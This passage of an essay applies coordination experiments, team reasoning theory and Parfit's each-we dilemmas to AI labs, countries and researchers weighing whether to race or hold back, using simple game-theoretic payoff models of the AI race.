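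Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, used a game that separates the theories more cleanly. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two numbers. The best plan for the pair is for both to choose 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, a player who picks 10 loses an average of 8, while the best choices, 2 and 3, lose an average of 5.2.

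The 44 participants in Amsterdam played the game twice. In one round, both players chose freely. In the other, a computer drew one player's number at random, and the other player knew this. The order of the rounds varied. Even when the computer drew a number, both people won or lost money, so kindness to the partner could affect choices equally in both rounds.

Of the 44 players, 28 chose 10 when their partner chose freely, but only 6 did when their partner's number was random. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people coordinate by treating each other's choices as random, since they behaved quite differently when the number really was random. They also didn't choose very well with a random partner. The most common choice was 1, which is marginally worse than 2, and only 11 per cent chose 2 or 3. Still, team reasoning does not explain the choices of the roughly one third of players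 who did not choose 10 even with a partner who chose freely.

People may have chosen 10 only because it is a round number and the largest available. Bardsley and Ule therefore ran a second experiment, with 90 new participants, in which the best number was 7, 8 or 5 and was harder to find. In the easiest version, matching on a prime number paid its full value and matching on any other number paid half, so 7 was the best choice. They expected the extra difficulty to make players doubt each other and fall back on low numbers.

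About half the players in each version chose the best number for the pair, 44 of the 90 in total. All 90 then played again with a partner whose number a computer had set to the best one for the pair. The players knew this rule but still had to work out the number, and again 44 chose it. Removing doubt about the partner did not increase the number of correct answers, so the main obstacle seems to have been the arithmetic. Doubt did have some effect, since 26 of the 35 people who changed their number between the rounds had chosen a lower number when their partner was free to choose. But most people who could find the best plan were willing to rely on a stranger to find it too.

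### Slightly different interests

All these coordination games give both players identical payoffs. Faillo and colleagues studied games in which the two players' payoffs can differ. Each game has three options and pays the players only if they both choose the same one. Two of the options mirror each other, and the third is always best for the pair.

In one game of this type, matching on the first option pays the two players 10 and 9 respectively, matching on the second pays them 9 and 10, and matching on the third pays them 9 each. As a pair, they have no basis for choosing between the first two options, so the third is the only one they can both be sure of matching on. Level-k players do badly because two level-1 players each choose the option that pays them 10, and two level-2 players each choose the option that pays the other 10, so neither pair matches.

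Neither theory fit all the results. Players were more likely to choose what was best for the pair if it also gave them more equal payoffs than the other options. They were less likely to do so if each of the other options, taken by itself, would have been better for both, as in the game with four tens and a nine. The second finding supports the guess about Nottingham. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people probably reason in two distinct ways, and that which one they use depends more on the game than on the person. They doubt that any single theory will explain coordination.

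Some experiments suggest that players coordinate less well when their interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) gave pairs two options, one of which had a label that stood out. When both options paid both players the same, players matched very often. When each player did even slightly better from a different option, they matched no more often than chance. In later experiments that presented similar games as a kind of silent bargaining, players still did better than chance, but conflict again reduced their success. Team reasoning alone cannot explain the effect of conflict, because the label still points to the same plan for the pair.

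### From two strangers to a whole field

These experiments make it fairly likely that some people reason as a team without being friends, talking or expecting to meet again. They also suggest that it would be a mistake to sort AI researchers into those who team reason and those who don't. The same researcher might do so when she thinks of her work as a shared safety problem and stop when she thinks of it as a race, as the players did when the story changed from charity to poker. (In the poker story, 11 per cent even gave up £1 of their own in order to finish further ahead of their partner. Only 1 per cent chose the equivalent option in the charity story.)

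Group size is a harder problem, since each of these games needed only one other person to do her part. Suppose that every member of a group independently does her part 54 times out of 56, the rate at which players chose high in Hi-Lo. If the plan needs everyone, a pair succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a group of ten 70 per cent, and a group of a hundred less than 3 per cent. The group of a hundred would almost always succeed if the plan needed only 90 per cent of them to take part. So for a field of thousands, the willingness of a typical member may matter less than how many absentees the plan can tolerate.

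The best plan would also be much harder for AI researchers to identify than it was for the players. The players knew all the payoffs, and their best plan was a number or a letter on a sheet of paper, yet half of Bardsley and Ule's players missed it once they had to do a little arithmetic. Researchers disagree about how large the risk is and whether holding back would reduce it, so two of them could both want to do their part and still act on different plans. Unlike the players, researchers can talk to each other, which could at least help them settle on one plan.

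Researchers may also give up more by cooperating than players do. A player in Colman and colleagues' second experiment gave up £1 by choosing C when her partner also chose C, whereas a researcher who holds back may give up a salary, shares in her company or work she loves. Results with small sums are weak evidence about what she would do, especially because competing companies would rarely gain equally from any plan.

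Bardsley and Ule suggest that their players may have come to see themselves as a group because they shared the same fate, each winning or losing whatever the other did. AI researchers share a fate only in part. A catastrophe as large as some of them fear would hit them all, but in the meantime the gains from continuing the work go far more to some people and companies than to others.

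## Each-we dilemmas and the situation of AI researchers

A joint plan that would leave everyone better off can fail because the gains are unequal. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained how this happens, first in the article *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) and then at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Many of his examples are about parents, but the argument applies to anyone who thinks she owes more to some people than to others, including an engineer who feels loyal to her company or country.

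### How a theory can defeat itself

Parfit starts from the aims that a theory of morality or rationality gives people. Some aims, such as the aim that fewer people die, are *agent-neutral*, meaning that everyone shares them. Others are *agent-relative* and differ from person to person. Common-sense morality, for example, gives each parent the aim that her own child does well.

A person *successfully follows* a theory if she does whichever of her possible acts best achieves the aims it gives her. Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if all the members of a group successfully follow it, each member's aims will be worse achieved than if none of them had. This happens even though nobody has misjudged the facts or lost her nerve.

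In Parfit's best-known example, two parents, A and B, cannot communicate, and each can save either her own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one. Parfit gives no numbers, but suppose the lesser harm means one week in hospital and the greater harm two. Each child faces both harms, so without help each would spend three weeks there. The table shows the weeks in hospital for A's child first and B's second. Lower numbers are better.

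| Weeks in hospital | B: helps own child | B: helps A's child |
|---|---|---|
| **A: helps own child** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A: helps B's child** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A shortens her own child's hospital stay by a week if she helps that child, and the same is true of B. But if both help their own child, each child spends two weeks in hospital, rather than the one week each would spend if both helped the other's child.

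This is a prisoner's dilemma even though neither parent is selfish, and it would remain one however devoted they were to their children. The dilemma also arises when parents want to look after their children themselves, rather than just wanting them to be well. In Parfit's example, each parent can either enable herself to give her child some benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a larger one.

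Each-we dilemmas may arise when a theory gives different people different aims, when each person's success depends partly on what the others do, and when no one's choice affects what the others choose. Two lawyers whose clients face a prisoner's dilemma will leave both clients worse off if each puts her own client first. Most governments believe they should put their own citizens first, and Parfit points out that if they all do so, the citizens of every country can end up worse off.

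The condition that no one's choice affects the others' is easy to overlook. Parfit thought that few two-person cases meet it, because people can usually see what others have done and respond. He had the same doubt about the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. If each could research new weapons in secret, each had to choose whether to do so without knowing the other's choice, but building and deploying them was much harder to do in secret. AI companies likewise keep some of their work secret and sell some of it, so they can respond to part of what their rivals do.

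### When self-defeat is an objection

If everyone in a prisoner's dilemma pursues her own interests, everyone does worse than if all had cooperated. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests, because that theory is about what each person should do, and each person achieves the best she can for herself. When people cooperate instead, he writes, "We do better, but each does worse." So if a researcher wants only money and interesting work, the fact that she and her colleagues would all do better by holding back does not show that she is irrational.

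Parfit thinks morality is different because, on most views, it has to answer the question of how we should all act, so an answer that defeats itself when everyone follows it is a bad one. He finds support in Kant, who asked each person to do only what she could rationally will everyone to do. No parent could will that all parents put their own children first when this is worse for every child, including hers. For Kantians, Parfit says, "the essence of morality is the move from *each* to *we*". He also argues that common-sense morality almost reaches this conclusion by itself. If the two parents could talk, each could do best for her own child by promising to help the other's, on condition that the other promised the same.

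He therefore proposes three revisions to common-sense morality, which he labels R1 to R3:

- R1: Where common-sense morality defeats itself, everyone should ideally do what will better achieve the aims of each.
- R2: Where people can contribute to something that benefits all their children, each should contribute if she believes that there will be at least *k* contributors.
- R3: In all such cases, each should give no priority to her own people if she believes that at least *k* others will do the same.

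The number *k* is the smallest number of contributors at which each contributor's child does better than if nobody had contributed. Suppose ten parents can each pay £35 into a scheme, and each payment gives every one of their ten children £10 of benefit. With three contributors, a contributor's child gets £30 of benefit at a cost of £35, and is worse off than with no scheme. With four, the child is £5 better off, so *k* is four. With all ten, each child is £65 better off. Yet however many others pay, a parent would do better for her own child by keeping her £35, since the child would lose only £10 of benefit. R2 therefore requires parents to do something that their own children's interests alone would not justify.

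Parfit accepts that love sets limits to this. Suppose two parents each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of her own or three of the other's. If both put their own first, they save two children when they could have saved six. He thinks a loving parent might find it impossible to put the other's children first, and that it is better on the whole for parents to have such love. But he finds this less plausible as an excuse for other loyalties. He says governments ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when that would be better for all their citizens. Loyalty to an employer seems an even weaker excuse.

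In *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, Hammerton (2020) cites four philosophers who argue that common-sense morality doesn't need these revisions because it already contains rules or assumptions that prevent it from defeating itself. He notes that Parfit made them a significant concession in 1986. A critic might also object that Parfit designed the revisions to fit just the problem cases. Hammerton replies that they correct a general mistake, which is to consider the effects of single acts and ignore the combined effects of a set of acts, though he adds that the philosopher Frank Jackson disputed whether this is a mistake. If common-sense morality already contains the needed rules, the practical advice may not be very different, because those rules would also forbid people from putting their own side first where this harms every side.

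In his later book *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit uses the term "each-we dilemmas" for cases in which, if each person rather than none does what is in some way better, together they do what is worse in the same way. He uses these cases to defend a version of Kant's test, which asks what everyone could rationally will everyone to do. Asking this can reveal what is wrong in these cases, which people will miss if they look only at the effects of their own acts.

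### A shared aim is not enough

Agent-neutral aims cannot produce an each-we dilemma. If the members of a group share an aim and together bring about the best outcome they could, none of them could have improved on it by acting differently, so each did the best she could for that aim. Each member's pursuit of the shared aim therefore never rules out the best outcome, though it doesn't guarantee it.

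Donald Regan illustrated this with two people called Whiff and Poof. Each has a button he can push or leave alone. Both care only about the total good that results, which the table shows.

| Total good | Poof: pushes | Poof: does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff: pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff: does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes his button. If Whiff alone pushed, the total would fall from 6 to 0, so he is right not to push, given what Poof is doing. The same is true of Poof. Each does the best he can for everyone, but the total is still 6, when it would have been 10 if both had pushed.

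This is a Hi-Lo game. Whiff should push only if he thinks the chance that Poof will push is above three eighths, and utilitarianism, when each person applies it alone, gives him no way to work out that chance. (Regan's solution was that each should find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do his part in the best plan for those people.)

Parfit discusses a similar case in which two people each have three options. If both choose the first, the outcome is only third-best, although each is doing the best she can given the other's choice. He says that a theory on which people should produce the best outcome is *indeterminate* here rather than self-defeating, because it fails to lead them towards the best outcome but does not lead them away from it.

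The two problems need different remedies. Once Whiff is confident enough that Poof will push, he will want to push too. In the parents' case, A could be certain that B will help A's child and still have reason, given her own aims, not to help B's. To solve her problem, A would also have to care about more than her own child or accept a rule like R2.

### What researchers are trying to achieve

Which of these problems AI researchers face depends on what they want. Parfit sorts aims by whether everyone shares them and by whether they concern what happens or what people do, and AI research supplies examples of all four combinations:

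| | About what happens | About what people do |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone shares the aim** | that AI causes no catastrophe | that whoever builds AI tests it properly |
| **The aim differs from person to person** | that my company or country leads | that I do not build anything dangerous |

Two researchers at rival companies may face an each-we dilemma if each wants their own company to lead, as an end in itself. Both might prefer a slow, careful contest to a fast, reckless one, while each would rather go faster whatever the other does. The same may be true of two officials who each want their own country to lead, or of two people who each want to publish first.

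Less obviously, the desire to keep one's own hands clean can also lead to an each-we dilemma. Hammerton discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless drugs stop them. Each has one drug, which prevents one killing if they take it themselves and two if they give it to the other. If each tries to personally kill as few people as possible, both will take their own drug and each will kill two children. If they swapped, each would kill one. Similarly, two researchers might each concentrate on withdrawing from dangerous work when each could have done more to get the other out of it.

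The thought that "we, the responsible ones" should get there first is harder to classify. It sounds agent-relative, but Parfit counts only ultimate aims, and the ultimate aim here may be to avoid a catastrophe. In that case, two companies that both think this way share the same aim and disagree about a fact, namely which of them is more careful.

Suppose each company thinks that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if neither races, 10 per cent if it alone races, 20 per cent if only its rival does, and 15 per cent if both do. Each would rather hold back if its rival does (5 is less than 10) and race if its rival races (15 is less than 20), so they are in a stag hunt, even though each has a high opinion of itself. If they instead put the risk when neither races at 12 per cent, perhaps because a careless third company would overtake them, each would prefer to race whatever the other did. They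 would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, despite wanting exactly the same thing. This is consistent with Parfit's proof, which concerns people who succeed in doing what is best, because at least one of these companies is mistaken about the facts.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Several recent models of AI racing are meant to identify which game the competitors are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, considers two sides that can each either build superintelligent AI or pause. The post makes these assumptions. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that wins and controls its AI gains *W*, and the other side loses *W*. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, in which case each side loses *D*.

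If one side pauses, the other can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* from building and 0 from pausing too. Pausing is therefore the best reply to a pause when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows one side's payoffs for values of *q* below and above the 10 per cent threshold, with *W* = 1 and *D* = 9.

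| One side's payoff if | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| both pause | 0 | 0 |
| it alone builds | 0.5 | −1 |
| both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| only the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, building is better whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, building is better only if the other side builds, so it is a stag hunt. The example is a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of a pause, who claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". With these payoffs, the threshold would reach even 50 per cent only if losing control were no worse than winning is good.

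The argument is correct given its assumptions, but the game switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a sharp threshold, while the difficulty of cooperating changes more gradually. Just above the threshold, a side must still be nearly certain that the other will pause before pausing makes sense. With the payoffs above, it needs about 90 per cent confidence when *q* is 11 per cent and about 44 per cent when *q* is 20 per cent. If each side needs 90 per cent confidence, a stag hunt will often end as a prisoner's dilemma does, with neither side pausing.

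The author points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But the confidence a side needs does depend on it. When *q* is 20 per cent, a side would need about 62 per cent confidence if the harm from losing were 3, rather than 44 per cent if it were 1. Ash's worry that a rival might build in secret therefore still counts against pausing, even in a stag hunt.

One reader of the post questioned whether *D* is so much larger than *W*. The reader suggested that, for an individual leader, superintelligent AI could make the difference between dying of old age and living approximately forever. The analysis also depends on the assumption that nothing happens if both sides pause. If someone else might build the AI instead, a joint pause is worth less than 0, and pausing would be the best reply to a pause only if the risk of losing control were higher.

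### Going slower without stopping

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Neither country can stop, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses only whether to go at a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect the risks.

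The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

By accelerating alone, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of coming first and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game in which both going slowly and both accelerating are Nash equilibria. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that the gain is 2:

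| One country's payoff if | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| it alone accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| only the other accelerates | 3 | 1 |

Despite the report's title, the result is conditional on how the danger compares with the prize for winning. This is close to the LessWrong result.

However large *c* is, accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates. This is because the model assumes that both countries lose the whole of *c* as soon as one of them accelerates. The second country adds no danger by joining in, and doing so improves its chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the example with *c* = 3, if the second country's acceleration added a further loss of more than 2 for itself, going slowly would be best whatever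 the other did, and the coordination problem would disappear. A second accelerating country probably does add some danger, so the model may overstate how hard the trap is to escape.

The report also considers countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives. A country that accelerates in one round can then expect its rival to accelerate in the next, and this threat can keep both at the baseline pace even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when both countries do better in the meantime if both go slowly than if both accelerate. They must also be able to detect each other's acceleration. If the current round may well be the last, retaliation may come too late to matter, so this kind of cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer.

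Repeated play does not always encourage cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In a single round, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Repeated play strengthens the incentives to compete in the model, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

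### More than two competitors

Real companies have options between racing and stopping. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of developing AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe.

When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they spend a larger share of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in the race and hope to win. As in RAND's model,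 the danger gives a company little reason to withdraw because withdrawing would not protect it. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain the same kind of behaviour by the United States and China, which are increasing their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic. Tan models the race as one in which each side tries to move before the other.

The Chicago model gives more reason for hope about what one company can do by itself. If a company can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Whether rivals would respond this way depends on their payoffs. In the RAND example with *c* = 3, a country that visibly bound itself to the baseline pace would give its rival good reason to do the same, but with *c* = 1, the commitment would only make it easier for the rival to win.

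Even with *c* = 3, an unenforceable promise to go slowly may not be enough, because Aumann's problem with promises in the stag hunt applies here too. A country that plans to accelerate gets 5 if its rival goes slowly and 3 if its rival accelerates, so it has a reason to promise to go slowly anyway.

### From a company to one researcher

The players in these models are companies and countries, each of which can noticeably change the risk by itself. A single researcher can't, so she may be in a different game from her employer.

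The thousand researchers in the earlier example could together lower the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 per cent by holding back. Suppose, generously, that each accounts for an equal share of the difference. One researcher then changes the risk by 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000. If holding back costs her a year's salary and she considers only the danger to herself, she gains by doing it alone only if she would give up more than 20,000 years' salary to escape the catastrophe. But if all thousand hold back, each researcher's risk falls by five percentage points, which is worth a year's salary to anyone who would give up more than 20 years' salary to escape. A researcher who would give up at most some amount between 20 and 20,000 years' salary is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with her colleagues. This could be true even if their companies were in a stag hunt.

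If she instead cares equally about everyone, she should hold back even if nobody else does. A one in 20,000 chance of saving eight billion people amounts to 400,000 lives saved on average, which is plainly worth more than a salary.

That conclusion generously assumes that each researcher accounts for an equal share. An employer can replace a researcher who leaves, so perhaps the risk would fall only if a few hundred left together. A thousand researchers who care only about humanity could then be stuck in the same position as Whiff and Poof when neither pushes his button.

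Any large group of researchers probably includes some who would stop if enough others did and some who would carry on regardless. It is hard to tell them apart while everyone is still working, and those who would carry on may find it more comfortable to say they are only waiting for the others. A researcher who hears that most of her colleagues are worried about catastrophe therefore still does not know whether they would give anything up to prevent it.

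## Which group counts as "we"

Team reasoning starts from the premise that "we" are the members of a group, but the theory doesn't specify which group. An AI researcher who thinks her work is dangerous belongs to at least four groups that could count as "we": her laboratory, all the laboratories in her country, the whole field, and humanity. She cannot simply do her part in each group's best joint plan, because those plans may conflict.

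Groups of very different sizes can count as "we". An article in the New Statesman (2020) gives friends, a cricket team and a country as examples of groups that can ask "What shall we do?" and then act on the answer. The group also does not need a mind of its own. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, argues that one person can hold an intention from her group's point of view, much as someone who has just phoned home can say "it's raining" and mean that it is raining there. The intention is in her mind, but it succeeds only if the group carries it out.

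A cricket team has a captain and a country has a government, but nobody can convene the whole field of AI research. Gold distinguishes seeing a group as a unit that acts from seeing oneself as part of it. A researcher may call herself part of the field without ever having thought of it as something that could make decisions. The reverse may be true of her company, since even an employee who feels no loyalty to it can see that it acts.

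### How a person comes to think as "we"

Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, uses the example of shoppers who avoided South African oranges in the 1980s to explain how people come to team reason. Such a shopper had to notice where the oranges came from, treat this as relevant to her choice, and then act on it. Similarly, a person who team reasons has to notice that she and others could act together, see the group's goal as a reason for her own choice, and act on that reason. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what takes her from noticing to acting.

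Bacharach thought that psychological processes determine which group a person thinks of as "we". In one of them, which he called affiliation, a person thinking about a group comes to think of it as "us". He speculated that this is more likely when people can see that everyone would do better by cooperating than at the equilibrium they would otherwise reach. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a player may also notice that the other could defect while she cooperates, which makes her less likely to identify with the pair. Both features can draw her attention, and she does not deliberate about which should prevail. On this view, it makes little sense to blame a researcher for thinking as an employee of her company, though one might blame a manager who made sure that she never thought as anything else.

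In Sugden's account, a person makes choices in coming to reason as a member of a team. She needs some confidence that the other members also see themselves as members, which she might get from their public commitments or from long experience of how they behave. She also has to endorse team reasoning as a way of deciding, and she could decline even if she were fully confident in the others. The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote his view that a team exists "to the extent that its members take themselves to be members". If he is right, AI researchers may not yet be a team.

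The two accounts also differ in what identifying with a group commits a person to. In Bacharach's theory, she takes on the group's goal and pursues it even if some members do not. In Sugden's, she is ready to do her part but need not want to pursue the goal if the others do not reciprocate.

Hurley wanted people to choose the unit of agency that best serves their goals. She pointed out that a group she belongs to "can bring about outcomes that I prefer to any that I could bring about" alone. A researcher following her advice would start with what she wants to happen in the world and then look for the group that could make it happen.

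Hurley's advice assumes that people can choose how they see a situation. Petersson doubts this. He argues that people can't decide to stop fearing something and start hoping for it, and that switching from "I" to "we" seems to be similar. But he accepts that people can influence their perspective indirectly. For example, a researcher who wanted to think more as a member of the field could spend time with people who do the same job at rival companies. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela thinks people can sometimes switch from "I" to "we" deliberately and for good reasons.

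### Four laboratories

A small example shows how much the choice of group matters. Suppose four laboratories, two in each of two countries, can each go fast or slow. Each fast laboratory takes 2 points' worth of business and influence from each slow one. It also increases the risk of a catastrophe, and each of the four laboratories loses 1 point because of that added risk.

A laboratory that speeds up gains 2 points relative to each of the other three, whatever they are doing, because it either starts taking points from them or stops losing points to them. The table shows how this changes the total for each group the laboratory belongs to.

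| Who "we" are | Gain from laboratories outside the group | Cost of the extra danger to the group | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| this laboratory | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| this country's two laboratories | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| all four laboratories | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The best plan for "we, this laboratory" is therefore to go fast. The best plan for "we, this country" is for both of its laboratories to go fast, whatever the other country does. Each laboratory then gains 2 points instead of 0 if the other country goes slowly, and loses 4 points instead of 6 if the other country goes fast. But the best plan for "we, the field" is for everyone to go slowly, because all four laboratories then get 0. If all four go fast, the gains cancel out and each loses 4 points.

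More generally, suppose *m* of *n* laboratories belong to the group. Each fast laboratory takes *g* from each slow one and reduces every laboratory's payoff by *r* through added danger. When a member speeds up, the group's total changes by *g*(*n* − *m*) − *rm*. Speeding up is therefore the best plan for any group with fewer than *gn*/(*g* + *r*) members. With the figures above, that threshold is about 2.7, so a group of three laboratories would do better by holding back, even if the fourth did not.

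These results depend on how many points each laboratory loses to the danger. If each lost more than 2, restraint would be best for the country too, and if each lost more than 6, even a laboratory thinking only of itself would slow down. The example also assumes that speed moves wealth from one laboratory to another without creating any. If each fast laboratory created more than 4 points of new wealth for itself, the field's total would rise when a laboratory sped up, and a laboratory reasoning as "we, the field" would choose speed.

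The example leaves out everyone who does not work in a laboratory. Suppose the danger from one more fast laboratory lowers these people's total payoff by 50 points, while earlier medicines and cheaper services raise it by *B* points. The net change for humanity is then *B* − 54, so restraint is best if *B* is less than 54 and speed is best if it is more. Widening the "we" therefore does not always favor restraint, because it adds people who would benefit if AI went well as well as people whom a catastrophe would harm.

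### Choosing a group without a neutral aim

Each row of the table is correct for its own group. A researcher who asks which group she *should* reason for will probably want to know which choice leads to the best result, but she needs a standard for "best". She should reason as a member of her laboratory by the laboratory's standard, and as a member of the field by the field's standard. The circularity problem arises because, in Bacharach and Sugden's view, every goal belongs to some agent, so she has no goal to choose by until she knows which agent she is acting for.

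Asking the question at a higher level does not help. Petersson quotes an argument by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie about two players in a prisoner's dilemma who must first decide whether to ask "what should I do?" or "what should we do?". The "I" question leads a player to defect and the "we" question leads her to cooperate, so choosing between them has the same payoffs as the original game. Her choice then depends on whether she asks which question *I* should ask, which leads to the "I" question, or which question *we* should ask, which leads to the "we" question. The same thing would happen if she went up another level.

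Hurley's proposal was meant to avoid this, and Gold finds two ways to read it. Hurley may have meant that an individual's own goals should settle the matter, but Gold cites Bardsley's objection that this favours the individual from the start. Or Hurley may have meant that morality supplies agent-neutral goals, which everyone should pursue whichever unit is acting. Gold replies that people usually think as individuals, so the individual's ethical views would still determine those goals.

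The reply to the second reading seems weaker. A researcher who wants fewer people to die wants the same thing whether she is thinking as herself, as an employee or as a member of the field. She can therefore compare groups by how much each could reduce the danger. If all four laboratories in the example are going fast, hers could remove a quarter of the added danger by slowing down, her country's two could remove half, and the field could remove all of it. She may have arrived at her aim by thinking as an individual, but the comparison doesn't depend on how she arrived at it.

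This gets only some researchers out of the circle. A researcher who mainly wants her company to win has no agent-neutral aim to start from, and Hurley's argument gives her no reason to adopt one. Even a researcher with such an aim has to consider whether a group is likely to act. The field could remove all the added danger if its members acted together, but if they won't, her laboratory may achieve more. In practice, Hurley's advice is hard to follow without something like Sugden's assurance.

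In *Why Should We Team Reason?*, Browne (2018) argues that Hurley fails to show that people need to become team members, because they can get the advantages of coordination and cooperation without doing so and will often do better by reasoning as individuals. Browne also raises the more general problem that the conditions that would make it rational for a member to team reason also make it unnecessary to become a member.

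The stag hunt illustrates how this could happen. Suppose a hunter will team reason only if she is sure the other hunter will go after the stag. Once she is sure, hunting stag is already her best reply, so she can choose it while thinking only of herself.

This is a good objection when the assurance comes from something such as a law or an enforceable contract. But a hunter may be sure of the other only because the other team reasons, so at least one of them has to. If neither does, each must again guess what the other will guess. Similarly, a researcher could rely on colleagues who think as members of the field without thinking that way herself, but not if none of them thought that way either. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to defend against Browne, because an individual in it who is confident that the others will cooperate does better by defecting.

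Anderson looks to morality for an answer. According to Gold, Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, holds that morality requires people to rise above their various identities and reconcile the demands these make by identifying with a community that includes them all. That community is Kant's Kingdom of Ends, an ideal community of rational beings who live under laws that each of them could make for all. Anderson admits that she has no argument that *rationality* requires this. (David Gauthier, who has tried for decades to show that cooperation is rational, likewise concedes that he has not managed to connect social morality with rational choice.)

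If Anderson is right, the researcher's widest loyalty should be to humanity, and she cannot settle what to do by thinking only as a member of her laboratory. But she would still need to know who will act. Most people have no direct say in how fast a laboratory trains its next model. A plan for humanity could include them as voters, but much of it would be instructions for the people who build AI. A researcher who took Anderson's advice would therefore soon be asking what the field should do.

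### What makes it easier or harder to identify with the field

AI researchers have some of what Bacharach and Sugden thought people need to see each other as "us". Researchers at competing companies have often taken similar courses and read the same papers, so each has a fair idea of how the others think. They meet at conferences and review each other's papers there without pay, each relying on others to do the same. Sugden thought long experience of other people's behaviour could provide assurance, and this reviewing is a modest example. Researchers also move between companies, as Coxon did, and someone with a career like his probably has friends at rival companies.

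It is less clear that these ties would help with restraint. Reviewing papers requires only a small sacrifice, and researchers who do it reliably might not make a larger one. Identifying with a group also does not settle what the group should aim at. Researchers give much of their admiration to people who make AI systems do new things, so one who strongly identifies with the field may be *less* willing to slow down if she thinks of "us" as the people who make progress.

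Commercial rivalry encourages researchers to think of "we" as their own laboratory. An employee who owns shares in her company gains financially when it gets ahead, and so do the colleagues she sees every day. Their common interest is concrete, while the field's common interest in avoiding a catastrophe is uncertain and may be years away. Rivalry also makes double-crossing easy to imagine, since a competitor could release the next model first if her laboratory slowed down.

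Secrecy is more of a problem for Sugden's account than for Bacharach's. A researcher can think of her counterparts elsewhere as "us" without knowing what they are working on. But if companies conceal their training methods and plans, she cannot easily learn whether the others are doing their parts, and Sugden would not expect her to act as a member of the team without that assurance.

National security makes researchers more likely to think of "we" as their country rather than their field. When governments treat AI as a contest between states, a researcher abroad may look like an opponent, and even friendly contact with him may seem suspicious. Bacharach thought that group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause, which suggests that identifying with a country can lead people to do things that their individual payoffs would never justify.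 Such identification could matter more for AI than the 2 points in the example suggest.

It is hard to say which of these influences is strongest. Gold points out that people belong to many groups, and that there is little or no research on which one a person will identify with. Anecdotes about AI researchers do not settle the question either. The Anthropic employee who wrote that "we" had all been saying what Coxon said may have meant people at Anthropic or people throughout the field.

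### The people who are not in the room

If AI researchers came to think of the field as "we", a small group of specialists would be making a joint decision about a risk to eight billion people. Someone outside the field could complain both that their decision might ignore her interests and that nobody asked her.

One reply is that the group that acts need not be the group whose good it serves. A lifeboat crew, for example, works as a team for the benefit of the people in the water, who do not row. In Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner pursues the good of a group even when some of its members are not team reasoning, so the "team", as Gold observes, can be smaller than the "group" whose interests it promotes. AI researchers could be the team and humanity the group.

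The reply fits less well with Sugden's theory, in which a team pursues outcomes that benefit all its own members. Such a team of researchers would still want to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them along with everyone else. But it would have much less reason to care about harms that fall mainly on outsiders, such as the loss of other people's jobs.

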